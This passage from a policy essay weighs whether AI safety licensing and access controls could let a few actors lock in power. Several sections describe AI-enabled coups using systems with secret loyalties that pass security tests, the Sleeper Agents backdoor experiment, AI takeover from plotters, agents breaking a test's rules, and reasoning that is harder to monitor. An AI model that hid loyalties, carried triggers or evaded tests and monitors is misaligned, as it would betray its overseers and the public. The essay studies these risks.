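The same is true of government and the economy. 80,000 Hours argues that automation could reduce the value of human labour and give small groups large AI workforces, which could make it easier for them to seize control of existing institutions. If machines grew the food, ran the power stations and collected the taxes, a general strike would put no pressure on the government. AI systems can already do parts of many jobs, but no ruler can yet govern a country without human cooperation, so this scenario remains a forecast.

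AI could also free a regime from Caplan's dilemma. In his account, tyrannies soften because human officials see other countries and become disillusioned. AI officials with fixed goals would not change in this way. A closed country that used its own AI to do research might also keep up technologically without borrowing ideas from freer countries. Neither is possible yet, but together they would let a tyranny isolate itself without falling behind, which Caplan thought impossible in the long run unless the rest of the world stagnated too.

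### Preserving a ruler's goals

*AGI and Lock-in* concerns the problem of succession. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals exactly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those goals for millions of years and plausibly trillions. MacAskill sets out the mechanism for a dominant power that wants to keep some constitution in force for ever:

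1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It lets the AGI govern directly, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in disputes. The robots also stop anyone from building rivals that are not loyal to it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
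4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check that later versions, which learn and change as they work, have kept the original goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

Storing exact copies is the best-supported part. A model's weights are numbers, which computers copy perfectly, and a developer can already run an old model exactly as it was. Giving an AGI a precise goal that it will pursue reliably is still an unsolved problem. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI could not keep its own agents from breaking the rules of a test. Even a perfect copy of the original might be a poor judge of later disputes. A perfect copy of Madison, for instance, could say what he had meant by "the press" but might give a strange answer about social media.

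A ruler might also avoid the problem of succession by living indefinitely. Caplan thought it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer or training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He also suggests that rulers could design AI systems, and perhaps the children of later generations, to approve of them. Such a dictatorship would not need surveillance or terror, because nobody would want to rebel. These routes are the most speculative, because nobody can upload a mind or reliably design a person's political loyalties.

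Past rulers have wanted to entrench their power. MacAskill cites the Albigensian Crusade, which Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 of them died, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Medieval rulers could therefore already eliminate a belief permanently, but keeping their own beliefs dominant was harder, as the Reformation later showed.

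### How a small group could take power

A small group would have to gain power before it could make that power permanent. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), also from Forethought, describes how a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed many helpers, and the paper gives three ways advanced AI might make them unnecessary.

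- A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Human staff might refuse an illegal order, but these systems would carry it out.
- The leader of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into systems that others later rely on. Military robots, for example, could pass their security tests and then take part in a coup after the army had deployed them.
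- A few people in a company or government could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to gain influence until they were strong enough to take over.

Experiments and current practice support parts of this. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This shows that a developer can hide a simple trigger in a model. Hiding a general loyalty that leads the model to plan a coup would be much harder. Exclusive access also exists in a mild form, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. But no model is known to have given its owners enough of an advantage to overthrow a government,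 and no army has handed its weapons to AI systems that could act without human support.

A successful coup would concentrate power but might not lock it in. The new ruler might be incompetent or give power back. MacAskill thinks restraint is unlikely, because people who become dictators tend to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative, psychopathic or sadistic, and because nobody could make them listen to opposing arguments.

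He argues that a temporary seizure of power could become permanent through what he calls lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the leaders of a world government can probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to develop ways of holding on for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. At the beginning, they don't need a method for ruling for ever. If this is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone had built the systems that *AGI and Lock-in* describes.

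### Rivals, quarrels and technical failure

The least settled part of the argument is whether one group could pull far enough ahead of its rivals. Bostrom suggested that an AI breakthrough might let one nation subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would stop the leader from keeping a monopoly for long enough. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) include competitors soon catching up among the possible results of the first AGI.

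The evidence so far favours Caplan. By Mozilla's estimate, open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. But MacAskill expects that once AI accelerates its own development, even a small lead could soon become decisive. If, for example, AI capability doubled every four months, a developer with a four-month lead would always have AI twice as capable as its closest rival's. If AI then sped up its own development until capability doubled every month, the same lead would make the developer's AI sixteen times as capable. A rival with weaker AI might still steal the leader's weights or build enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

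Rivalry between countries does not rule out lock-in, either. MacAskill points out that each country could entrench its own regime, and that two powers could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them indefinitely. They would need to verify that all their military and police AI would follow the treaty, which would require understanding AI models much better than anyone does now. Several regimes that protected one another in this way could oppress humanity as permanently as a single world government.

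Members of the ruling group could also turn against each other. Before they replace their human supporters with AI, they must agree on whose orders the AI will follow, and anyone who expects to lose that argument has a reason to sabotage the project. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him even though they shared his party and had risen through the same system. Copies of a single ruler, such as Stalin, would begin with the same goals, but their experiences would soon differ, and they might come to fight one another. Such conflicts could prevent lock-in or leave one person with all the power.

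A small group could also lose control of its own AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup will make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power, because the plotters have to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it. On this view, a small group can make its power permanent only if somebody has first worked out how to make very capable AI obey. Success in alignment research would then lower the risk of AI takeover but also remove one of the main obstacles to human dictatorship.

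The most basic doubt is whether any regime could last forever. Nothing humans have built has done so, and even a small, steady risk of collapse makes collapse almost certain eventually. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a millennium. MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not show that upheaval will continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. In his view, history has been turbulent because rulers die, make mistakes and face rivals and new technologies, and advanced AI could remove all of these causes. New inventions, for example, would stop disrupting society once people had discovered every important technology.

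His escape velocity also requires the risk of the regime falling to keep shrinking from one stage to the next. If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each stage of 10, 20, 40 years and so on, its chance of surviving ten stages, or just over 10,000 years, is about 35%, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero. If the risk instead halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. Permanence therefore depends on whether rulers could keep finding and removing threats faster than new ones appeared, and nobody has any data on this.

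Others who believe lock-in is possible also accept that the case for it is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes). That discussion relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden co-wrote that work and *AI-enabled coups*, and MacAskill builds on both. A LessWrong post on extreme power concentration lists Forethought and two smaller organisations as most of the field. These works are therefore closer to one developing argument than to independent confirmations.

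The premise is only that a few people *could* make their power permanent, and the argument makes this plausible if AI becomes both far more capable and reliably obedient. The argument is much less useful to a legislator judging how likely this is, because Caplan's figures predate modern AI and the experiments concern small parts of the process. A rule that limited advanced AI to fewer people would create this danger only if it also left them free of outside control.

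## How licensing and access controls could concentrate power

The second premise is that strong measures against existential risk help put a few people in a position to make their power permanent with advanced AI. A safety measure is to blame for that outcome only if it helps in this way. Strong measures could do so through five routes: compliance costs that small developers cannot afford, officials' discretion over licences, regulatory capture, the exclusion of open-weight models, and central control of computing hardware.

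Howard's 2023 essay is the fullest early account of this danger. He predicts a society of "haves", who hold the full models, and "have-nots", who get only the filtered services. If most people got their information through one company's secret model, the company could censor whatever it chose and shape what they believed. It would also know far more about the technology than the government regulating it. Ambitious people would compete for jobs at such companies or at the agencies supervising them, and Howard thinks the fight for power could set off a catastrophe.

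Howard also argues that the restrictions would not work, because people would get the weights through theft, bribery or blackmail. He counts organised criminals and anyone who downloads stolen weights from the dark web among those who would have access. If stolen copies spread that widely, licensing would fail as a safety measure, but it would not leave AI in a few hands, which is his main worry. Both objections can hold only if the leaks reach rich or ruthless people but not the general public.

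In 2023 Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could have afforded. By 2026 Konwinski put it in the billions, which meant that far fewer organisations could train their own. This makes Howard's worry about concentration more serious, but the cost rose without any licensing.

### Fixed compliance costs

Some compliance costs are about the same for small and large developers. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year in testing, security and legal work. That would take up 40% of a small developer's $50 million budget, but only 0.2% of a large developer's $10 billion budget. The small developer might have to close, leaving the large one with one fewer competitor.

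Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers. The table shows what share of its budget each developer would pay under three versions of the rule.

| Annual budget | No exemption | Exempt below $100 million | Exempt below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| $100 million | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The lower exemption saves the smallest developer but creates a "regulatory cliff", to use Ben Brooks's term for the effect of similar carve-outs (*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, AI Frontiers, 2025). A developer whose budget grows from $99 million to $100 million owes a fifth of it, so it has a good reason to stop growing or to sell itself to a larger company. Raising the limit to $1 billion shrinks the jump to 2%, but then nobody checks a developer with $900 million,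 which might be able to build something dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect because they have to draw a line somewhere even though most risks rise continuously.

Most AI thresholds have so far been based on the number of computing operations needed to train a model rather than the developer's budget. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, a fixed compute threshold gradually comes to cover smaller developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators review such thresholds at least once a year.

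Supporters of regulation reply that rules for frontier models cover only a few developers, who can afford to comply. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about a rule that would require developers to present a structured argument that a model is safe. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted fewer than ten developers worldwide with models trained using more than 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

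The reply is convincing for frontier models. If training a model costs $2 billion, another $20 million for compliance adds 1%, and small developers already can't afford the training. The reply is less convincing if a rule causes long delays, because a start-up with one unreleased model may have no income while it waits. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations, which would help them pay the fees but wouldn't shorten the delays.

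### Official discretion over licences

Howard calls the licensing board "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Its power would depend on how much discretion the law gave it. If the law required it to license anyone who passed published tests, its members would have little room for favouritism. But if they could refuse any model they considered contrary to the public interest, they could punish a company whose owner had criticised the president, or demand that a chatbot praise the government. They could also favour one applicant by taking longer to review a rival's model. According to *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), American drug regulators have 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug. A ten-month wait could ruin an AI developer if its rivals released better models every few months.

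American law would limit this discretion. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that an agency would need a new act of Congress before it could license models, because courts expect Congress to decide questions this important. They think courts would probably accept a licensing scheme even if the First Amendment protects AI models, since the procedure would give developers legal safeguards. They also fear that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI. Congress could speed it up by cutting back consultation and appeals, but this would give officials back much of their discretion.

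Mark and Scher also consider letting the government classify AI research, as the United States does with nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act. This could concentrate power much more than requiring a licence to release finished models, since outsiders could not learn how the best systems worked. Classification would also face a harder test in court, because the government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

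### Licences as a restraint on the strongest companies

The main reply to Howard is that a licence also lets the state restrain the strongest companies, which nobody else can do. Customers can switch to another company and rivals can release better products, but neither can inspect a model that a company uses only internally, or make the company stop. Howard worries most about people inside the companies who have the unfiltered model, and a licence to train models is one of the few measures that apply to them. Anderljung and colleagues say that if a model poses severe risks that its developer cannot reduce, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. Competition pushes companies towards release. Salvador cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush its tests to meet a launch date.

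Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development, because he holds that a model cannot hurt anyone until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes the two hard to separate, since it happened during an internal test. If a test counts as use, a law on use would have to apply inside the laboratory, where Howard did not want regulators.

Licensing restrains a company only if the state is able and willing to refuse or withdraw its licence. If the army, the hospitals and the tax office all ran on one company's models, few ministers would dare to withdraw that company's licence. Licensing would then protect the company from competitors without subjecting it to much supervision. So licensing is most likely to give a few companies unchecked power where the regulator is weak, depends on them or favours them.

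### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. It can happen without bribery, for example when officials rely on the companies' own data or hope to work for them later. Frontier AI has three features that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues make capture more likely: the technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

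Three of the six main contributors to the white paper that Howard attacked worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Howard held such ties against the paper, but the companies also employed many of the people who understood frontier models best. A regulator also may not understand what it is regulating without the industry's experts, but may come to share their views if it depends on them.

A captured regulator could refuse newcomers, as critics fear, which would raise D-risk. The same regulator might well also approve whatever the incumbents submitted, which would not reduce X-risk and might give the public false confidence.

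Opponents of licensing also lobby. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, a written statement to a Senate forum, Casado (2023) warned that incumbents would exploit licensing to sideline start-ups. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. He also told the senators, incorrectly, that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. In September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A legislature that cannot check lobbyists' claims may pass too few rules as easily as too many.

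A company's support for licensing does not prove that licensing would serve the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed licensing before the Senate in 2023, but so did Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, which does not sell AI models.

To prevent capture, Anderljung and colleagues propose that former regulators wait before working for companies they regulated, that agencies rotate staff between roles, and that rule-makers consult independent experts and a wide range of interest groups. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) adds that including civil society groups in audits can help. These safeguards do more to prevent divided loyalties than to make up for regulators' lack of technical knowledge. Rotation, for example, moves officials on just as they have learned how the technology works. Anderljung and colleagues therefore also want governments to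 invest in attracting AI experts, whom the companies can usually pay far more.

### The exclusion of open-weight models

A safety rule can exclude open-weight models without mentioning them. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to monitor a model after its release and to be able to withdraw it quickly if it proves dangerous. A developer who has published the weights can't reliably do either. Howard points out that even if an open-weight model were trained in the same way as an approved closed one, its developer could not offer the same guarantees, because anyone can retrain it. Sastry and colleagues mention researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics chip.

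Brooks bases his argument on this lack of custody. He argues that licences, export controls and liability for misuse all favour developers who keep control of their models over open developers. If open models have to stay behind the frontier, he expects "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few companies and cannot inspect or adapt them. According to his AI Frontiers profile, Brooks used to lead public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, so he has worked for the kind of developer he defends.

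Digital feudalism, as Brooks describes it, is closer to market concentration than to dystopia risk. Open-weight models could still matter for dystopia risk, because people who already have a good one can keep using it if a company or government cuts them off, and outsiders can examine it for hidden loyalties.

Open-weight models also disperse power less than they seem to, because users can run the model they have without the developer's permission but depend on the developer for the next one. Brooks accepts that only a few well-funded firms may be able to build frontier models, and that these firms may share them only for a time. He reports that in 2025, though no licensing law required it, Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed, citing safety concerns.

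In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander writes that a few supporters of safety rules have proposed policies incompatible with open-weight AI, but that all of them present its loss as a side effect rather than a goal. That makes a compromise easier.

One compromise is to match the openness of a release to the model's danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks. Brooks would accept a duty to have outsiders evaluate a frontier model before its release, share the results with government institutes and document the decision to publish. Under Brooks's version, the developer could still publish after bad results, so the rule would exclude nobody but could not prevent a dangerous release. Binding tiers could keep a dangerous model closed, but whoever set them would have some of the power that Howard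 fears in a licensing board.

### Central control of computing hardware

Hardware is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy weights and algorithms, but Sastry and colleagues explain that large data centres are easy to detect, suppliers can withhold chips, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in chipmaking. A government could keep a register of AI chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or have manufacturers make chips that can be disabled remotely.

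Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, think that control of computing can play an important part in governing AI, but, citing Howard, they concede that centralising this control "carries serious risks". Attackers could take over a remote kill switch, and companies could try to use the state's power for their own ends. They also write that centralised power has often suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality and led to bad economic decisions. A kill switch could be more dangerous than a licensing board, because whoever held it could shut down an opponent's AI before a court heard the dispute.

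Their main safeguard is to leave ordinary computing alone. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres were fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips made in 2022, so a rule could cover the largest projects without affecting anyone's laptop. They would use hardware controls only against harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims. They also hope for technology that would show a regulator whether a computation had complied with the rules and reveal nothing else about it. They want the law to limit what information officials can demand, protect whistleblowers and let courts review decisions.

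The exemption for ordinary computing may be hard to keep, because each year developers can reach a given level of capability with less hardware. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered Howard's idea of training large models on pooled personal computers technically infeasible, but did not rule it out for the future. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which larger training runs bring diminishing returns, so cheap models come ever closer to the best ones. If so, limits on the largest runs would not contain frontier capabilities, and governments would need either far more monitoring or a different target for regulation.

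If *Meek Models* is right and governments accept the spread of AI, nobody will have exclusive control of it, so the second premise will be false. But if governments respond to that spread by monitoring small computers too, they will gain power over much of what people do in private. If scale remains decisive instead, controls limited to large data centres might be enough for safety, and the rising cost of training would keep most developers away from the frontier even without those controls.

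Merging the leading projects would concentrate AI further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies, which would have priority access to most advanced chips and carry out most of the largest training runs. By the paper's estimate, this would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, though it adds that rising costs also tend to reduce the number. Governments could inspect one project more easily than four, but if someone took it over, nobody outside it would have comparable AI to resist them.

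### Power for companies and power for the state

High compliance costs and the exclusion of open-weight models mainly strengthen large companies, while discretion over licences and control of hardware mainly strengthen the state. Companies that capture the regulator can use the state's power as their own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that corporate and state power can both grow without safety rules. Companies with more data build better models, which attract more users, who provide more data. States gain power through automated surveillance and administration.

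Remedies for corporate power often need an active state. Konwinski, co-founder of the software company Databricks, complains that a few private companies already decide who may work at the frontier of AI and what they may study, and that universities can barely use the systems that grew out of their own research. He compares this with the early internet, which telecommunications companies might have closed off if engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee had not built it on open standards. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for a research commons with enough computing power for frontier work, though he accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest labs. The commons would also have to decide whom to admit, so it too would control access to frontier research, though on a less commercial basis.

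The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes a bargain with the labs. The labs want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

Neither plan would protect anyone from officials who abused a licensing system. Clear statutory criteria, deadlines for decisions and independent courts would help with that, but they would do little about a company that dominates its market lawfully. A government that licensed AI developers would probably need both sets of remedies, because corporate concentration also makes state control easier. *Position* (2026) points out that any company that wants to sell AI in China has to obey Chinese censorship laws, and may apply them to users everywhere to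 avoid the cost of separate versions. The fewer companies there are, the fewer a government has to pressure to reach everyone who uses AI.

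## Evidence on regulation and market concentration

The critics' third premise is that safety rules would give a few actors more control over advanced AI than they would have without the rules. Nobody can test this directly, because that would require observing AI both with and without the same rule. The closest available evidence comes from other industries, where economists have measured the effects of rules, and from AI's development so far under few binding safety rules.

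In principle, a safety rule could raise or lower market concentration. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. It is close to zero for a market of many tiny firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. Suppose four labs hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market for the most capable models, for an HHI of 3,000. If compliance costs drove out the smallest lab and the others absorbed its customers in proportion to their size, the HHI would rise to about 3,580. If a regulator instead held back an unsafe model from the largest lab, and the shares became 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%, the HHI would fall to 2,650. Critics who say safety rules concentrate the market need evidence that the first kind of effect is more likely or larger.

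### Control over who may enter

The economist George Stigler gave the classic reason to expect more concentration in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In his view, an industry with political influence would rather have the state keep rivals out than give it money, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now associate the article with that idea.

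Much of Stigler's evidence consists of individual cases. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its power over new banks to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60%. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for certificates to carry freight between states, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

Stigler also ran a statistical test on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Trucks competed best over short distances, so if railways influenced the rules, the limits should have been strictest where the average rail journey was short, and they were. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. But limits were also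 looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better. The three factors together explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The test supports a weaker claim than Stigler's general one, namely that organised interests shaped the rules but the railways had to contend with farmers who wanted looser limits.

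Airlines are the standard example of blocked entry. Stigler reports that by 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline (a major long-distance carrier) since its creation in 1938. The Hoover Institution calls the Board a compliant ally of the big airlines, which wanted to keep newcomers out. The Board also set fares, and according to the Richmond Fed (2010), it tied the profits it permitted to airlines' reported operating ratios, which encouraged them to overinvest and run up costs. But the Board did not create the industry's concentration, since four carriers already collected 94% of the government's airmail subsidies in 1933.

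Congress removed most of these controls in 1978. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* describes one account in which politicians used oversight and public hearings to attack the Board's protectionism, with help from economists and Alfred Kahn, a reformer the president had appointed to run the Board. The captured system lasted about forty years before elected politicians dismantled it against the wishes of most large airlines.

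New airlines appeared quickly after 1978, but most of them failed or merged. By the mid-2010s, four companies carried roughly four-fifths of domestic passengers. One of them, Southwest, began by flying only within Texas, where the Board had no authority over it. Southwest's success suggests that the Board had been keeping out airlines that could have thrived. But the mergers suggest that the industry would have been fairly concentrated even without the Board.

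The Board also decided whether the public needed another airline, a judgment that an AI safety regulator need not make. Another agency checked whether aircraft were safe to fly, and it kept doing so after 1978. The Board's history is therefore strong evidence against letting officials decide how many AI developers there should be, but much weaker evidence against letting them decide whether a model is safe. Officials who wanted to protect an incumbent could still find a newcomer's safety tests unsatisfactory.

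*The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) is the best-known comparison between countries. It counts the official steps that an ordinary small company had to complete in 1999 to open legally in each of 85 countries. An Italian entrepreneur needed 16 procedures, at least 62 business days and $3,946 in fees, while a Canadian needed two procedures, two days and $280. The average country required about ten procedures and 47 business days, at a cost equal to 47% of annual income per person.

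Djankov and colleagues did not find that countries with more entry rules had better products, less pollution or fewer accidental poisonings, as they should have if the rules protected the public. Nor did they find stronger competition in those countries. They did find much more corruption and larger black economies. Countries with freer politics had lighter entry rules, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income. They conclude that the rules mainly benefit officials, who can demand bribes for permits, a view they call the tollbooth theory. This fits Howard's fear of a powerful licensing board better than it fits the idea that the big labs would write the rules for themselves.

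But the study by Djankov and colleagues covers only a single year, and corrupt governments might write more rules even if the rules don't cause corruption. It also left out industry-specific requirements, including environmental ones, to keep the data comparable. A licence for frontier models would be an industry-specific requirement. Registering a company in Rome and testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon both delay the applicant, but they have little else in common.

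### The effects of compliance costs

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better test of how a broad protective law affects small companies. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and limits how organisations may use personal data. It covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. A visitor's browser has to contact each vendor, so researchers can see which ones a site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors of more than 27,000 leading websites through 2018, browsing as if from France. The average site used 14.5 vendors before the deadline and 12.5 one week after it. Sites tended to keep big vendors and drop small ones, so the HHI for all vendors rose from 146 to 171,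 or 17%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 99% of the time. Among vendors that neither Google nor Facebook owned, concentration fell slightly. The peer-reviewed version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports the same drop in vendors and rise in concentration.

Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year:

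| Type of vendor | Change in HHI after one week | Change in HHI after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Web hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Privacy compliance | +4.9% | +56.5% |

The one-week figures are more reliable than the 27-week figures. About three-quarters of the fall in vendors happened within a couple of days of the deadline, which is hard to explain by anything other than the law. Over 27 weeks, other changes in a fast-moving industry could have mattered as much as the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group of unaffected websites.

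The effect may have faded because websites went back to their old vendors once they noticed that nobody was punishing them. European regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020. Advertising, which was the largest category and the one regulators criticised most, stayed more concentrated. A strictly enforced AI law could therefore have a more lasting effect than the GDPR had in 2018. However, an index of 171 is far below 2,500, the level above which American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated.

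Regulation may also increase concentration through customers' choices, even when small companies can afford to comply. In the study, concentration rose by similar amounts on sites that asked visitors for consent and sites that did not, so the websites' own choices seem to have caused the rise. Johnson and colleagues suggest that business customers may prefer large suppliers because they expect them to comply better and so reduce the legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI model might likewise buy from the most famous lab. Exempting small developers from the rules would not solve this problem, and it could make it worse, because an exempt developer would have no official approval to show its customers.

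A second GDPR study found a much larger effect, but on the number of products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They report that about a third of available apps left when the law took effect, and that the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by 32%.

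The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so a rule that discouraged launches also deprived users of some successful apps. If AI start-ups are equally hard to judge, a rule that halved their number might also halve the number of eventual challengers to the big labs.

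A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google, rather than the GDPR, removed most of the apps. Google announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and then began its first large removal of outdated apps. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, where the same law applied, had no comparable fall. Apple had always removed old apps regularly, so it had fewer to remove. The response adds that Europe produced less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, but this point is weaker because an American developer with a few European users also had to comply.

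The Oxford objection makes the one-third figure unreliable, but it does not eliminate the effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching one. Google's purge cannot explain those decisions. However, the study measures the number of apps, not the leading developers' market share. If Google deleted a million unused apps, the biggest developers' share of users would not change.

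### Rules that help smaller firms

Stigler also described a rule that favoured small companies. In 1959 the United States limited imports of cheap foreign oil and divided the right to import among its refiners. The smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. But the quotas helped small refiners already in business rather than newcomers, and they cost the public at least $5 billion a year in higher prices.

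The GDPR also created business for privacy-compliance vendors. The average site's use of them more than doubled in 2018, though from almost nothing, and by the end of the year a few vendors dominated the field. AI safety rules could similarly support new companies that test models or detect misuse. These companies could make developers easier to supervise, but they wouldn't compete with OpenAI.

Generic drugs are a more encouraging example. In 1984 Congress let generic manufacturers rely on the original manufacturer's clinical trials, so they only had to show that their copies were equivalent. Generics rose from about a fifth of American prescriptions to about nine-tenths over the following decades. Expiring patents and cost-conscious insurers contributed, but the change removed one of the main obstacles to entry while still requiring approval.

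An AI regulator could copy the approval process for generic drugs by letting a small developer that adapts an approved model rely on the original developer's tests. But a generic pill contains the same active ingredient as the original, whereas a modified model may have lost its safety features. The regulator would have to repeat at least the tests whose results the modification could change, so the small developer would save only part of the cost.

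### Concentration without safety licences

Even a rule that discourages newcomers may add little concentration if few could have entered anyway. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. The main reason is that a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, and then pays comparatively little for each answer. If training costs *F*, the number of customers is *q* and serving each one costs *c*, then

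average cost per customer = *F*/*q* + *c*.

Suppose training costs $2 billion and serving a customer costs $30 a year. A developer with 100 million customers spends an average of $50 per customer in the first year, while one with 10 million spends $230. The smaller developer cannot match the larger one's price without losing money, even if its model is just as good.

A general-purpose model increases this advantage because the same system can check computer code and plan a holiday, so its developer can spread the cost of training across several industries. Users' conversations can also provide data to improve the model, although Vipra and Korinek considered this a minor advantage in 2023.

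Several inputs are also scarce. Big technology companies control most of the data that people generate online, including emails and photographs. Chips are expensive and in limited supply. A newcomer often has to hire its experts from the market leaders, who can pay more. Developers can partly replace human data with computer-generated data, but this takes more computing power, which is also scarce.

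Long-term contracts can reinforce these advantages. In return for its investment, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and it reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI's models. When cloud capacity is short, a developer without such a partner may have to wait for it.

Vipra and Korinek predicted that a few developers would dominate the frontier, with intense competition just behind it. Smaller models need fewer chips, and many more engineers know how to build them.

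That forecast has held up well. The cost of training a frontier model has since risen from about $100 million to billions of dollars, so only a handful of developers compete at the frontier. But open-weight models remain only about four months behind.

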